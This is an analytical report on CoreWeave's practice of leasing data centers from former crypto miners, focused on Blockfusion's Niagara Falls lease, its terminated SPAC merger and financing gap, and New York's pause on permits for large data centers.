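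## Why CoreWeave rents from former crypto miners

If Blockfusion's first hall opened in late 2028, CoreWeave would owe rent on it until late 2043. The AI companies that would pay to use the chips inside usually sign for about five years. Much of CoreWeave's business is managing this gap. It leases data center space for a decade or more, borrows to fill the space with chips, and sells computing time on shorter contracts.

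Renting makes this growth affordable. Data centers commonly cost $10 million or more per megawatt to build, without chips, so building the 3,700 MW that CoreWeave had contracted by mid-2026 would cost at least $37 billion, about what it plans to spend on all its capital projects this year. When CoreWeave rents, the landlord pays for the building and CoreWeave can spend its own money on chips.

Former miners have electrical power, and they are probably also more willing than other landlords to take CoreWeave as a tenant. An established data center owner can often fill its space with companies like Microsoft or Google, which are much less likely to default. A former miner with no record in AI has fewer tenants to choose from.

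### A 15-year rent and a five-year customer

Suppose CoreWeave rents 10 MW for 15 years at $2.2 million per megawatt a year, the average in Blockfusion's June estimate. It buys $300 million of chips and signs one customer for five years at $100 million a year. The chip cost is illustrative, but the customer's price is close to what CoreWeave earns, since its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was slightly under $10 million for each megawatt it was running in June.

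| $ million a year | Years 1–5, first customer | Years 6–15, no customer | Years 6–15, new customer for the old chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Rent | −22 | −22 | −22 |
| Electricity | −7 | 0 | −7 |
| Chips, spread over five years | −60 | 0 | 0 |
| Left for staff, interest and profit | 11 | −22 | 11 |

The five-year contract covers only $110 million of the $330 million in rent. If the customer leaves and nobody replaces it, paying for empty halls for two and a half years would use up all the money left over from the first five years.

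Once the first customer has paid for the chips, CoreWeave could charge a new one 60% less and keep the same surplus. It couldn't do this for ten years, because chips wear out and newer ones do more work for the same electricity. At some point CoreWeave would have to borrow hundreds of millions of dollars again to buy new chips, and find a customer to justify the borrowing. Rent is a fairly small part of CoreWeave's costs, but it's the part the company can't stop paying.

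### How 85 megawatts compares with the rest of CoreWeave

CoreWeave had about 1,500 MW running and about 3,700 MW under contract on 30 June 2026, according to The Energy Mag. Blockfusion's 85 MW would be 2.3% of the contracted total. CoreWeave added nearly 500 MW of running capacity in the quarter ending that day, and at that pace it would add 85 MW in about 16 days.

CoreWeave's debt was about $46.9 billion at the end of September, as Dina (2026) reported in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*. Its operating income for the quarter was $207 million, while its interest was $846 million. Operating income is calculated after subtracting depreciation, the yearly write-down of the chips. Depreciation takes no cash, so CoreWeave had more money coming in than the operating income suggests. But after capital spending, it still had a shortfall of $7.5 billion for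 the quarter, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026) in *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*.

That debt doesn't include most of what CoreWeave will owe its landlords. Under US accounting rules, a lease on an unbuilt hall doesn't appear on the tenant's balance sheet until the landlord hands the hall over. No up-to-date total for these commitments was found, so the figure here is a rough estimate. About 2,200 MW of CoreWeave's contracted power was not yet running in June. If CoreWeave rented all of that capacity for 15 years at $1.9 million per megawatt a year, the rent would total around $60 billion. The true figure is probably lower because CoreWeave owns some of its sites.

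The Niagara Falls rent would average $187 million a year, about what CoreWeave now pays in interest every 20 days. This one lease probably wouldn't affect whether CoreWeave stays solvent.

### Core Scientific, Galaxy and Applied Digital

Three of CoreWeave's main landlords came from mining. By the end of 2025 they had leased it the following capacity:

| Landlord | Link to mining | Leased to CoreWeave | Term |
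|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific | One of the largest US bitcoin miners | About 590 MW at six sites | 12 years |
| Galaxy | Bought a bitcoin mine in western Texas in 2022 | 526 MW | 15 years |
| Applied Digital | Began by housing miners' machines | 400 MW | 15 years |

Together that is about 1,500 MW. CoreWeave reported 2,900 MW of total contracted power in its *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), so these three landlords accounted for roughly half, if CoreWeave counts megawatts the same way they do. The Blockfusion lease therefore follows a familiar pattern for CoreWeave, on a much smaller scale.

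In July 2025, CoreWeave tried to buy Core Scientific, the biggest of the three, for about $9 billion in CoreWeave shares. It said the purchase would eliminate more than $10 billion of future lease costs. The number of shares offered was fixed, so the offer lost value when CoreWeave's share price fell. By the time of the vote on 30 October 2025, Core Scientific's shares were trading above the value of the offer, and CoreWeave had refused to raise its bid. Core Scientific's largest active shareholder, the investment firm Two Seas Capital, campaigned against the deal, and the shareholders voted it down. CoreWeave remains Core Scientific's tenant.

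### What CoreWeave's promise to pay is worth

Tenant credit is how lenders rate a tenant's ability to keep paying the rent. It matters even with a take-or-pay clause, because a tenant with no money can't pay.

In 2022, Core Scientific housed mining machines for Celsius, a crypto lender that went bankrupt that July and stopped paying its electricity charges from Core Scientific in full. Core Scientific had to keep buying the power. It filed for bankruptcy itself that December, and named the unpaid Celsius bills, a low bitcoin price and expensive electricity as causes.

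US bankruptcy law also limits what a landlord can recover. If a bankrupt tenant gives up a lease, the landlord can claim the rent for one year or for 15% of the remaining term, whichever is greater, up to a maximum of three years. On a new 15-year lease, the limit is two and a quarter years. At Niagara Falls, the landlord could claim about $350 million to $420 million of the $2.8 billion that Blockfusion estimated, depending on how the court calculates the limit. Unless the landlord held a deposit or other security, it would be one of CoreWeave's unsecured creditors and might receive only part of its claim.

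This is the worst case. A bankrupt company can also keep a lease, but then it has to pay the overdue rent. CoreWeave would presumably keep its profitable sites, since it can't make money from its chips without a building to run them in. The landlord's position depends a good deal on whether its site still has paying customers.

Wheatley reported in November that some of CoreWeave's bonds had recently yielded more than 16% a year. A yield that high means investors want a lot of compensation for the risk of not being repaid. Nitin Agrawal, CoreWeave's finance chief, said that at current yields, the parent company didn't intend to issue more unsecured debt through 2027.

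CoreWeave can borrow much more cheaply when it pledges a customer's payments to the lender, because the lender then relies mainly on the customer's credit. It was planning such a loan in November, and Dina reported that early talks pointed to a yield of 7% to 7.5%. Dina also reported that CoreWeave expected an investment-grade rating, which means that a rating agency considers default unlikely. CoreWeave had also raised about $4.2 billion in convertible notes and closed a $2.6 billion loan during the third quarter.

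A landlord's claim on CoreWeave is generally more like the unsecured bonds than this loan, although lenders whose chips sit in a rented hall also want CoreWeave to pay the rent. If the Niagara Falls rent starts at $154 million a year and rises 2.7% annually, as inferred above from Blockfusion's totals, an investor who wanted a 7.25% yield would value the 15 years of rent at about $1.6 billion at the start of the lease. An investor who wanted 16% would value it at about $1 billion. The $600 million difference is a rough measure of how much CoreWeave's credit could matter to Blockfusion.

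CoreWeave is now turning to its customers for cash. It took in $2.1 billion in customer advances in the third quarter, more than its operating cash flow, according to Global Data Center Hub, and it expected about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits over the following three months. Chief executive Michael Intrator said most of the capital for 2027 would come from customers and hardware partners such as Nvidia. For a landlord, prepayments are evidence of strong demand and carry less risk of default than bonds. But customers that have paid in advance will pay CoreWeave less later, when it will still owe the same rent.

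CoreWeave disclosed in a September 2025 securities filing that Nvidia had agreed, through 13 April 2032, to buy any computing capacity CoreWeave couldn't sell to its own customers. The order had an initial value of $6.3 billion. Nvidia's obligation applies only if CoreWeave delivers working capacity.

Nvidia can afford this, so the agreement reduces the risk of CoreWeave running short of customers in the next few years. It gives a landlord in Niagara Falls much less protection. If rent began in late 2028, Nvidia's commitment would cover about three and a half of the 15 years, and it would end before most five-year customer contracts signed that year expired. The initial $6.3 billion equals only about five months of CoreWeave's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Nvidia would also pay CoreWeave, not the landlord, and CoreWeave could spend the money on something other than rent.

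### Guarantors and rents in comparable leases

Some landlords solve the credit problem by having a stronger company guarantee the tenant's obligations. In August 2025, TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner whose Lake Mariner campus is in the same county as Niagara Falls, leased more than 360 MW to the AI cloud company Fluidstack under ten-year contracts worth $6.7 billion. Google agreed to back $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations, just under half, and received rights to buy TeraWulf shares. TeraWulf's lenders could then rely on Google's credit for that part of the money.

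Google went further with Fluidstack's December 2025 lease from Hut 8, backstopping the tenant's obligations for the whole 15-year base term, according to Hut 8 (2025).

Hut 8's lease of December 2026 has no known guarantor. Hut 8 did not name the tenant, a developer of frontier AI models (EconoTimes, *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out*, 2026). Applied Digital also kept its tenant's name secret when it announced an 18-year lease on 23 November, but described the tenant as an investment-grade hyperscaler (Faisal, *Applied Digital Signs $5.4 Billion, 18-Year Hyperscaler Lease*, 2026). Hyperscalers are the very large cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, and one with an investment-grade credit rating doesn't need a guarantor.

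| Landlord and tenant | Capacity | Base term | Base value | Average rent per MW a year | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeraWulf, Fluidstack (August 2025) | Over 360 MW of computing | 10 years | $6.7 billion | $1.9 million | Google, for $3.2 billion |
| Hut 8, Fluidstack (December 2025) | 245 MW of computing | 15 years | $7.0 billion | $1.9 million | Google, for the base term |
| Applied Digital, unnamed hyperscaler (November 2026) | 150 MW of computing | 18 years | $5.4 billion | $2.0 million | None named |
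| Hut 8, unnamed AI developer (December 2026) | About 200 MW from the utility | 18 years | $7.2 billion | $2.0 million | None named |
| Blockfusion, CoreWeave (June 2026 estimate) | 85 MW of computing | 15 years | $2.8 billion | $2.2 million | None known |

The rent per megawatt for Hut 8's newest lease looks lower than it is because the 200 MW is the site's whole electricity supply, including power for cooling. Hut 8's lease with Fluidstack has 245 MW of computing and 330 MW from the utility. At that ratio, 200 MW would support about 148 MW of computing, and the average rent would be $2.7 million a year per megawatt of computing.

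A longer lease also has a higher average annual rent if the rent rises every year. Hut 8's rent rises by 3% a year, so its first-year rent would be about $308 million, or $2.1 million per megawatt of computing, compared with about $1.8 million for Blockfusion.

Blockfusion's estimate therefore seems realistic for late 2026. Its average is above those of the 2025 leases, as expected with a weaker tenant and no guarantor, and below what Hut 8 seems to be getting. Five leases in different states are too few to tell how much of the difference comes from credit. Landlords' own totals can also be inconsistent. EconoTimes noticed that the $35.4 billion Hut 8 gave for all its AI leases doesn't match the $26.6 billion in its November filing plus the new $7.2 billion.

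The lease with CoreWeave probably has no outside guarantor. Neither Holloway nor ServerNews mentions one, and Blockfusion had good reason to announce one, since it was trying to use the lease to raise money. Hut 8 mentioned Google's backstop near the top of its press release. Nvidia is a conceivable guarantor, since it invested $2 billion in CoreWeave in January 2026 and the two companies said they would use Nvidia's financial strength to help CoreWeave obtain land, power and buildings. But nothing connects that promise to Niagara Falls. CoreWeave more likely provided a deposit or a bank's letter of credit, which landlords often ask for and don't usually publicize.

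### What CoreWeave gets for the risk

Renting from former miners mainly helps CoreWeave get data centers sooner. Hut 8, for example, aims to finish construction at its new site by mid-2027, four to seven months after announcing the lease. This schedule is possible because the site's 200 MW of power is already connected and running. By comparison, Applied Digital expects to start delivering on its November lease in the first half of 2028.

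Mining machines seem to be using that power now. According to secwatch.observer, Hut 8 disclosed a notice on the day it announced the lease to remove about 200 MW of machines it houses for American Bitcoin, a mining company it controls. The revised contract provides for payments of up to about $461 million, presumably to compensate American Bitcoin for leaving. If so, Hut 8 and its partners value an early start at more than a year of expected income from the lease.

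Hut 8's date is only a target, and an ambitious one for the company's first in-house data center construction project. Better evidence that renting is fast comes from CoreWeave, which grew from about 590 MW running in September 2025 to 1,500 MW nine months later. Not all of the increase came from former miners, but few companies could have built 900 MW for themselves in that time.

In November 2025 CoreWeave disclosed that a data center developer was behind schedule, and it lowered its revenue forecast for the year from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion. It said the affected customer had agreed to a later schedule and the contract would keep its full value (Fortune, 2025). The Wall Street Journal later identified the developer as Core Scientific and the site as Denton, Texas, where heavy rain had delayed the work.

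CoreWeave's reassurance is partly fair, because the company lost time but kept the customer. However, it owed interest during the delay, and a customer with more alternatives might have left. If 85 MW in Niagara Falls opened two months late, CoreWeave would wait for about $140 million of customer revenue, at $10 million per megawatt a year, while Blockfusion would wait for about $26 million of rent. Blockfusion controls the schedule but has much less at stake, so CoreWeave has good reason to insist on penalties for delays.

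Mining gives a company experience in buying cheap power and running simple machines, but not in building liquid-cooled halls with backup power. Landlords usually hire experienced firms to fill this gap. Hut 8 (2026), for instance, named the equipment maker Vertiv and the engineering company Jacobs as partners for a 352 MW lease in Texas. The Next Web's *Hut 8 signs a 15-year, $9.8bn lease for the first phase* describes Hut 8 as having turned from miner to AI landlord in about 18 months, but this reflects signed leases more than finished buildings. Applied Digital is a stronger example, because it had handed CoreWeave a first 100 MW building in North Dakota by the end of 2025.

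Blockfusion has hired established designers too, but it has not finished an AI hall. CoreWeave can take that risk because it has many other landlords. If Blockfusion never builds, CoreWeave loses about 2% of its contracted power and little money, unless it paid something in advance.

The landlord can't spread its risk in the same way, because it depends on one tenant. CoreWeave has leased all 526 MW of computing capacity in the first three phases of Galaxy's Texas campus, so if CoreWeave stopped paying, Galaxy would lose all the rent from those phases. Blockfusion would be just as dependent on CoreWeave in Niagara Falls, without Galaxy's other businesses to fall back on.

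If CoreWeave defaulted now, its landlords could probably find new tenants soon. One benchmark put the rental price of an H100 chip at $3.10 an hour on 24 November 2026, up about 41%, according to EconoTimes. Prices also rose for the A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, so even six-year-old chips are in demand. But CoreWeave is most likely to default in a slump, when its customers have stopped renewing and other AI cloud companies are also short of money. Blockfusion would then be competing for a new tenant with CoreWeave's other landlords, most of which have much larger sites.

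## How Blockfusion planned to pay for construction, and how its merger ended

Blockfusion estimates that the first phase of construction needs at least $900 million. In June 2026, it announced about $208 million in financing. The financing was not binding and depended entirely on the merger that Blockfusion ended on 1 December. As of early December, Blockfusion has announced no replacement funding, and neither it nor CoreWeave has announced an end to the lease.

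### What the $900 million would build

On their November 2025 investor call, Blockfusion and Blue Acquisition Corp said their forecasts assumed at least $900 million for the initial upgrade and construction, plus about $10.5 million for each megawatt of expansion. They did not say how many megawatts the $900 million would cover. At $10.5 million per megawatt, it would pay for about 86 MW, almost exactly the capacity guaranteed in the letter of intent seven months later, so the $900 million probably covers the full rebuild of the present site.

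Another reading is that the $900 million would upgrade only the existing 50 MW, and the 56 MW needed to reach 106 MW would cost another $590 million. The total would then be about $17.5 million per megawatt of computing, which seems too expensive for a building without chips.

The larger campus would cost far more on either reading. If 85 MW costs $900 million, adding 215 MW at $10.5 million per MW would bring the total to about $3.2 billion, seven times Blockfusion's value under the merger agreement.

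Martini told investors that the merger would provide the equity for "critical first steps", and Blockfusion never claimed that it would pay for everything. Trivedi was more optimistic on the same call, saying that "the only remaining step is capital", but Blockfusion still lacked nearly all the capital it needed.

### How a SPAC merger brings in cash

Blue raised $201.25 million from the public in June 2025 and put all of it in trust, according to SPAC Research's *Blue Acquisition Corp*. The trust holds the money until the SPAC completes a merger or returns it to shareholders. Investors paid $10 for each unit, which was one share and the right to a tenth of another if Blue completed a merger. By 31 March 2026, interest had increased the trust to $207.45 million, or $10.31 a share, according to Blue Acquisition Corp.'s *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the SEC.

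After a SPAC agrees to a merger, it has to prepare detailed information about the target for its shareholders. The SEC reviews this information before shareholders receive it and vote on the merger. Shareholders can also redeem their shares for their portion of the cash in the trust, even if they vote for the merger.

Most shareholders have good reason to redeem their shares. Someone who paid $10 could get back more than $10.31 and keep the right, which trades separately from the share. Keeping the shares makes sense only for investors who think the merged company's shares will be worth more than the cash.

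Redemptions can leave little money in the trust, as a merger in August 2026 shows. Shareholders of Bleichroeder Acquisition Corp. II approved its merger with Pasqal, a quantum computing company, but redeemed about 90.6% of the public shares, according to secwatch.observer's *Shareholders approve Pasqal business combination; ~26M shares redeemed* (2026). Pasqal still had about $360 million available when the merger closed, according to secwatch.observer's *Bleichroeder completes business combination with Pasqal; shares to trade as PSQL* (2026). The remaining 2.7 million shares, at a typical $10 or so each, would have supplied less than $30 million of that.

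The rest must have come from other sources. SPACs and their targets often sell new shares or notes privately to large investors, who pay when the merger closes. The merged company then receives this money and whatever is left in the trust, minus fees. The merger would have made both Blue and Blockfusion subsidiaries of a new listed company, according to Blue Acquisition Corp.'s *Form 8-K* (2026).

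### From $200 million of equity to $175 million of notes

In November 2025, Blockfusion originally planned to raise about $200 million. Half the trust, a little over $100 million, would stay in, and a private sale of new shares at $10 each would have had to bring in nearly as much.

By June 2026 the plan relied mostly on debt. Blockfusion announced a term sheet with proposed terms for $175 million of convertible notes. Sona Asset Management, a credit investment firm, would be the lead investor. Sona would also agree not to redeem about 3.3 million Blue shares, which would keep about $33 million in the trust, and would receive extra shares in return. The June announcement didn't mention a private sale of new shares at $10.

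Blockfusion did not explain the change, but investors probably weren't eager to buy its shares. Blue's stock price also suggests this. On 6 August, five weeks after Blockfusion had announced a possible $2.8 billion of rent, the price was $10.49, according to BamSEC's *Blue Acquisition Corp. Unit*, a page that lists the merger documents. That was little more than the cash in Blue's trust, which was about $10.43 a share if the trust kept earning interest at the rate of early 2026.

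Convertible notes give a lender like Sona some protection if the shares do badly. The notes would pay interest in cash, and their holders could exchange them for shares at a price above the merger valuation. If that price were $12.50, for example, the $175 million in notes would convert into 14 million shares, and the holders would gain from converting only if the stock rose above $12.50. Otherwise they could collect interest and wait for repayment.

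Blockfusion would have to pay that interest while it was still building. It did not publish the rate, but at an illustrative 8% the notes would cost $14 million a year, or $21 million over 18 months of construction. CoreWeave would pay no rent during that time, so some of the borrowed money would go toward interest.

The total raised would have depended on redemptions:

| Public shareholders who stay in | Cash from the trust | Trust plus notes | Shortfall from $900 million |
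|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | $207 million | $382 million | $518 million |
| Half, as assumed in November 2025 | $104 million | $279 million | $621 million |
| Only Sona, with 3.3 million shares | $33 million | $208 million | $692 million |

These amounts are before fees. Blue's underwriters, the banks that sold its shares, were due another $7 million if a merger closed. If Sona alone had stayed in, that fee would have used up a fifth of the money from the trust. Blockfusion also planned to use some of the proceeds for working capital and other transaction costs.

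Blockfusion would also have given up a lot of stock for the $33 million. Blue's side would have owned about 13 million shares in the merged company: the 7.07 million that Blue's founders had bought for $25,000, Sona's shares, the other shares that the founders and underwriters held, and the shares owed to holders of rights. At $10 each, that is $130 million of stock for $33 million of cash, unless the founders had agreed to give some up. The deal would have been much better for Blockfusion's owners if few of Blue's shareholders had redeemed their shares.

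### How the parts depended on each other

Sona and the other investors would not buy the notes until Blockfusion had signed the anchor lease, agreed to buy land for the expansion and closed the merger. The merger in turn required a minimum amount of cash, and the notes were the largest expected source of it.

| Part of the plan | What it needed | Known position on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $175 million of notes | Anchor lease, land agreements, closed merger and final contracts | Lease signed in September, no land purchase announced, merger not closed |
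| $33 million kept in the trust | A binding agreement with Sona and a closed merger | No binding agreement announced |
| Merger | Minimum cash, votes by both companies' shareholders, regulatory and stock exchange requirements | At least one condition unmet |
| Project loans | Probably the lease, building permits and money from the owner | None announced |

This kind of dependence is common in mergers, and lawyers usually deal with it by closing everything on the same day. Each party delivers its money or signature in advance, but nothing takes effect until all of them have arrived, so a delay in one can hold up the rest.

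Blockfusion's plan failed even though the company got the lease in September. The lease was arguably the hardest part of the plan to secure, because a large outside company had to commit for 15 years.

The land condition is a little surprising. It made the financing for the first phase depend on land that the phase might not need, since Blockfusion seems to have thought that 85 MW would fit on its existing site. The noteholders probably wanted a stake in the 300 MW campus, where their conversion right could be worth much more.

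### Borrowing against the lease

Blockfusion also planned to borrow against the lease, and project loans would presumably have covered most of the remaining $692 million. A project loan usually goes to the company that owns the site, in this case North East Data. The lender takes a claim on the property and the lease, pays out the loan as construction progresses, and is repaid from the rent. If the borrower defaults, the lender can take over the site and the lease.

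Lenders usually want the owner to put in money first, often 20% to 30% of the cost. The $208 million would have been 23% of $900 million, so the June package makes more sense as the owner's contribution than as an attempt to pay for the whole project. The notes would have been debt for the parent company, but the project lender could treat them much like equity as long as its own claim on the site and the rent came first.

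The lease could probably support a loan of this size. The table compares what Blockfusion would owe each year if it borrowed $692 million and repaid it in equal yearly amounts over the 15-year lease with the first-year rent of $154 million, inferred earlier from Blockfusion's estimate, and the company's forecast of $132 million in EBITDA for 2030, reported in Benzinga's *Blockfusion USA And Blue Acquisition Corp Has Entered Into A Definitive Business* (2025). EBITDA is earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, a rough measure of the cash available to pay lenders.

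| Interest rate | Yearly loan payment | First-year rent ÷ payment | 2030 EBITDA ÷ payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | $86 million | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 12% | $102 million | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 16% | $124 million | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Lenders typically want income to be at least 1.2 to 1.5 times the loan payments. At 9% interest, the project meets that standard on either measure. At 16%, close to the yield on CoreWeave's riskier bonds in November, even a modest cost overrun could leave too little income to cover the payments.

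This calculation leaves out interest during construction, which would come to about $47 million at 9% if half of the loan was outstanding on average for 18 months. It is unclear whether the $900 million includes this interest. The calculation also assumes that CoreWeave pays for electricity and other running costs, or that the EBITDA forecast already accounts for them.

The bigger problem is that CoreWeave would pay no rent until the data center was built. A project lender would be relying on a company that has never finished an AI data center, and a small owner may not be able to cover overruns. The lender would probably ask for a fixed-price construction contract, a cash reserve and proof that the extra electricity was available, and CoreWeave's promise to pay would not help meet any of these requirements.

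Applied Digital also needed separate funding for the North Dakota campus that it leased to CoreWeave. Although it expected about $7 billion in rent over roughly 15 years, its financing included a $150 million convertible preferred equity facility, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Lowenstein Represents Applied Digital in 7B AI Infrastructure Agreement with CoreWeave*. Preferred equity ranks behind debt but ahead of ordinary shares. The facility was close in size to Blockfusion's planned notes. But Applied Digital was already publicly traded, so investors who converted could sell their shares on the stock market, while Blockfusion needed the merger to offer investors that option.

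### Six amendments, then a termination

The two sides amended the merger agreement six times between March and September 2026. The first amendment raised the share of the merged company reserved for the staff incentive plan from 5% to 8% and increased the board from seven members to nine, according to Blue Acquisition Corp. Neither change addressed the funding gap, and the larger incentive plan would have further diluted other shareholders.

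The third amendment came on the day Blockfusion announced the notes. It is ten pages long, at least twice the length of each of the first, second and fourth. It therefore probably made larger changes, perhaps to fit the new financing. The last three amendments followed over the next twelve weeks. Companies often use such amendments to extend a deadline, but it's unclear whether these did.

The merger agreement set 30 November as the deadline for closing. Blockfusion gave notice the next day that it was terminating the agreement under section 8.1(b), because the companies had not met or waived all the closing conditions in time, according to secwatch.observer. The termination was disclosed on 2 December in a Form 8-K, which companies use to report major events to the SEC.

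Blockfusion has not publicly said which condition failed. In June, the remaining conditions included shareholder approval, a minimum amount of cash, and regulatory and stock exchange requirements. No record was found of a shareholder vote or of the SEC clearing the registration statement. If the SEC review was unfinished, Blue's shareholders could not have voted, and the merger would have run out of time even with the money ready. If the review was finished, a cash shortage is a more likely explanation.

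Blockfusion sent the notice, which may mean that it wanted to leave the merger. The two companies could instead have agreed to a seventh amendment. Blue's own deadline for completing a merger was 16 March 2027, which would have allowed another three and a half months.

Signing the lease also gave Blockfusion's owners a reason to want better terms. Alberto Pontonio, an adviser to Blue, told investors in November 2025 that data center companies with signed AI leases typically traded at more than 20 times EBITDA. The merger valued Blockfusion at 3.6 times the EBITDA it hoped to reach in 2030. A multiple of 20 would be far too generous for a company that still had to raise $900 million and build the halls, but applied to the 2030 forecast it would give $2.6 billion. The owners could reasonably have thought in December that $450 million, agreed before there was a lease, was too low.

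The simpler explanation is that the two companies couldn't complete the merger. A company that leaves for a better offer usually wants to announce it soon, and Blockfusion has announced nothing. This is only weak evidence so far, because Blockfusion had only just become free to announce another deal when it gave notice, and negotiations can take months.

It was a poor time to raise money for an AI project. Wheatley reported that CoreWeave's own shares had been sliding before its November results. No source has linked the fall in AI shares to the end of the merger.

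Emiliano Lo Manto signed the notice as Blockfusion's chief executive, while the June announcement named Alex Martini in that role. They are probably the same person, because the script of the November 2025 call lists the chief executive as "Alex Martini - Lo Manto".

No public response from Blue has turned up. US companies generally have four business days to report the end of a major contract, which gave Blue until 7 December. Blue's public shareholders still have their claim on the trust, so they have lost little except time. But the founders' shares will be worth almost nothing if Blue finds no other company to merge with.

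Blue was also short of cash, with about $359,000 outside the trust and $1.5 million in accrued expenses at the end of March. secwatch.observer lists no termination fee, so Blue may have to find another target without compensation for a year of legal work. It could ask shareholders for more time, but they would normally get another chance to redeem their shares.

### What is left of the financing

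The notes can't go ahead on the June terms, because one condition was that the merger close. Sona could still lend to Blockfusion privately, but the notes were to convert into shares of a listed company, and the right to convert into shares that are hard to sell is worth much less. Sona would probably want a higher interest rate, a larger stake or a claim on the property in return. The promise not to redeem Blue shares no longer helps Blockfusion.

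Blockfusion's existing business can't cover the shortfall. Its management forecast net revenue of $3 million for 2026, and even if all of that were profit, earning $900 million at that rate would take 300 years.

The lease is now Blockfusion's best asset for raising money. Blockfusion could offer an infrastructure fund a large share of North East Data in exchange for funding the owner's contribution, then look for a project loan. It could also sell the site to a more experienced developer or ask CoreWeave for an advance on the rent. CoreWeave might buy the site itself, since it tried to buy Core Scientific, a much larger landlord, in 2025. There is no evidence that Blockfusion is pursuing any of these options.

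Each would probably leave the current owners with less of the project than the merger plan, under which they expected a majority stake and management expected voting control. A buyer will know that Blockfusion has a tenant waiting and no announced way to pay for the building. But with private funding, Blockfusion would avoid a stock market listing, a shareholder vote and the founders' 7 million shares.

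### Whether CoreWeave still has a lease

The CoreWeave lease is probably still in force. It is separate from the merger agreement and has different parties, so the end of the merger would not automatically end it unless the lease required the merger to close.

The Form 8-K is also mild evidence that the lease survived. A company that has to report the end of one major contract would normally have to report the end of another, and the $2.8 billion lease is by far the biggest contract Blockfusion is known to have. The automated summary on secwatch.observer mentions only the merger agreement and its related documents, though it could have missed a passing reference to the lease. The filing is also little evidence of anything that happened after 2 December.

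CoreWeave has little reason to cancel right away. It probably owes no rent while the halls are unbuilt, and Blockfusion's estimated rent looks no higher than what Hut 8 is getting for a new site. If prices keep rising, CoreWeave gains by keeping an old contract. Waiting hurts CoreWeave only if it has promised the Niagara Falls capacity to a customer or ordered chips for it.

The greater danger to the lease is a missed deadline. If the lease requires Blockfusion to show by the end of March 2027 that it has enough money to build, and Blockfusion can't, CoreWeave could leave in April without claiming a breach of contract. If the only deadline is for delivery, Blockfusion might have until 2028 or later. The lease could also let Blockfusion withdraw if it can't find financing, though CoreWeave would have had less reason to agree to that.

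No public document shows which of these applies, whether CoreWeave knew before 1 December that the merger would end, or whether CoreWeave has agreed to give Blockfusion more time.

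## New York's pause on large data centers and the local debate

Even if Blockfusion finds new funding, it may have to wait for state permits. On 14 July 2026, two months before the lease announcement, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that pauses some environmental permits for data centers of 50 MW or more. The pause probably covers the 85 MW that Blockfusion guaranteed in June and almost certainly covers the 300 MW campus, but it may not cover a refit of the existing mine. Neither Blockfusion nor the state appears to have said publicly how the order applies to the campus.

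### What the order pauses

Executive Order No. 62 directs New York's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) to set aside applications for discretionary permits to build or expand a large data center. A permit is discretionary if officials can refuse it or attach conditions after weighing the case. The order may affect air, water, wetlands and stormwater permits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). The pause applies to new applications and to any that DEC had not declared complete by 14 July.

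Developers can still get approvals that DEC gives to anyone who meets the rules, such as registrations and coverage under existing general permits for discharging water, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). The order also doesn't affect local permits, so Niagara Falls can keep approving zoning changes and issuing building permits.

Under the definition, as Davis Polk describes it, a data center is one or more facilities on the same or adjoining sites that house computing equipment. The equipment must provide data storage, cloud computing or content delivery around the clock, and must consume, or be able to consume, 50 MW or more. Facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt. An AI cloud company could try to argue that training models is research, but the examples of exempt research are quantum computing,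 biomedicine and a state-backed academic computing consortium, which are very different from CoreWeave's business.

The length of the pause is uncertain because it ends only when the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, submits a final study of the environmental effects of data centers. The governor's office expects this to take up to a year. In *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* (2026), Kosek and Lee write that the study must be finished within 12 months, but they also call that a target. Two law firms, Davis Wright Tremaine and Greenberg Traurig (in *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting*), found no deadline for the study in the order. The order does set a 12-month deadline for a separate report on water use, which may explain the disagreement. If the study takes longer than a year, the pause will probably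 continue past July 2027.

### The rules the state is writing

State agencies have several other tasks to finish in the meantime. Some of the deadlines come from the order and some from a proceeding on large electricity users that was already open:

| Task | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Guide to what towns can ask of data center developers | Mid-September 2026 |
| Working group on grid connections | Start by mid-September 2026, report by mid-October |
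| Technical conference on large electricity users | 31 December 2026 |
| White paper proposing rules for connecting them | 12 February 2027 |
| Review of the rules on taking water | July 2027 |
| Environmental study that ends the pause | None in the order, by most accounts |

These rules could cost Blockfusion more than the pause. A draft of the guide for towns suggested that developers contribute $1 million per megawatt of power demand to the host community, according to Greenberg Traurig. For the 106 MW site, that would be $106 million, or about half the $208 million in financing Blockfusion announced in June. If the city counted only the added power, the contribution would be about $56 million. The guide is meant to help towns negotiate and doesn't oblige anyone to pay, so Niagara Falls could settle for less.

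The state is also considering a fund that data centers would pay into for grid improvements before they connect. The fund might include an insurance pool in case a developer cancels a project after a utility has built equipment for it. No dollar amounts have been found. Contributions due before construction would be especially hard on Blockfusion, which has no announced funding.

### Whether the pause covers the Blockfusion campus

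The pause can delay work in Niagara Falls only if the site reaches 50 MW, the work counts as construction or expansion, and the work requires a discretionary DEC permit. The table applies these conditions to the four sizes Blockfusion has discussed. The total power figures for 85 MW and 300 MW of computing use the 1.25 ratio inferred earlier from the company's figures.

| Case | Total power | Construction or expansion? | Likely result |
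|---|---|---|---|
| Refit the existing mine | 46 or 50 MW | Arguable | Unclear |
| Deliver the guaranteed 85 MW of computing | About 106 MW | Yes | Paused if it needs a discretionary permit, which is likely |
| Fill the site's 106 MW | 106 MW | Yes | The same, since this is probably the same project |
| Expand to 300 MW of computing | About 375 MW | Yes, on new land | Almost certainly paused |

The small difference between Blockfusion's two figures for the mine matters because 46 MW is below the threshold and 50 MW is exactly on it. The words "can consume" suggest that the state would count the power the equipment is able to draw, in which case running it at half power wouldn't bring the site below the threshold.

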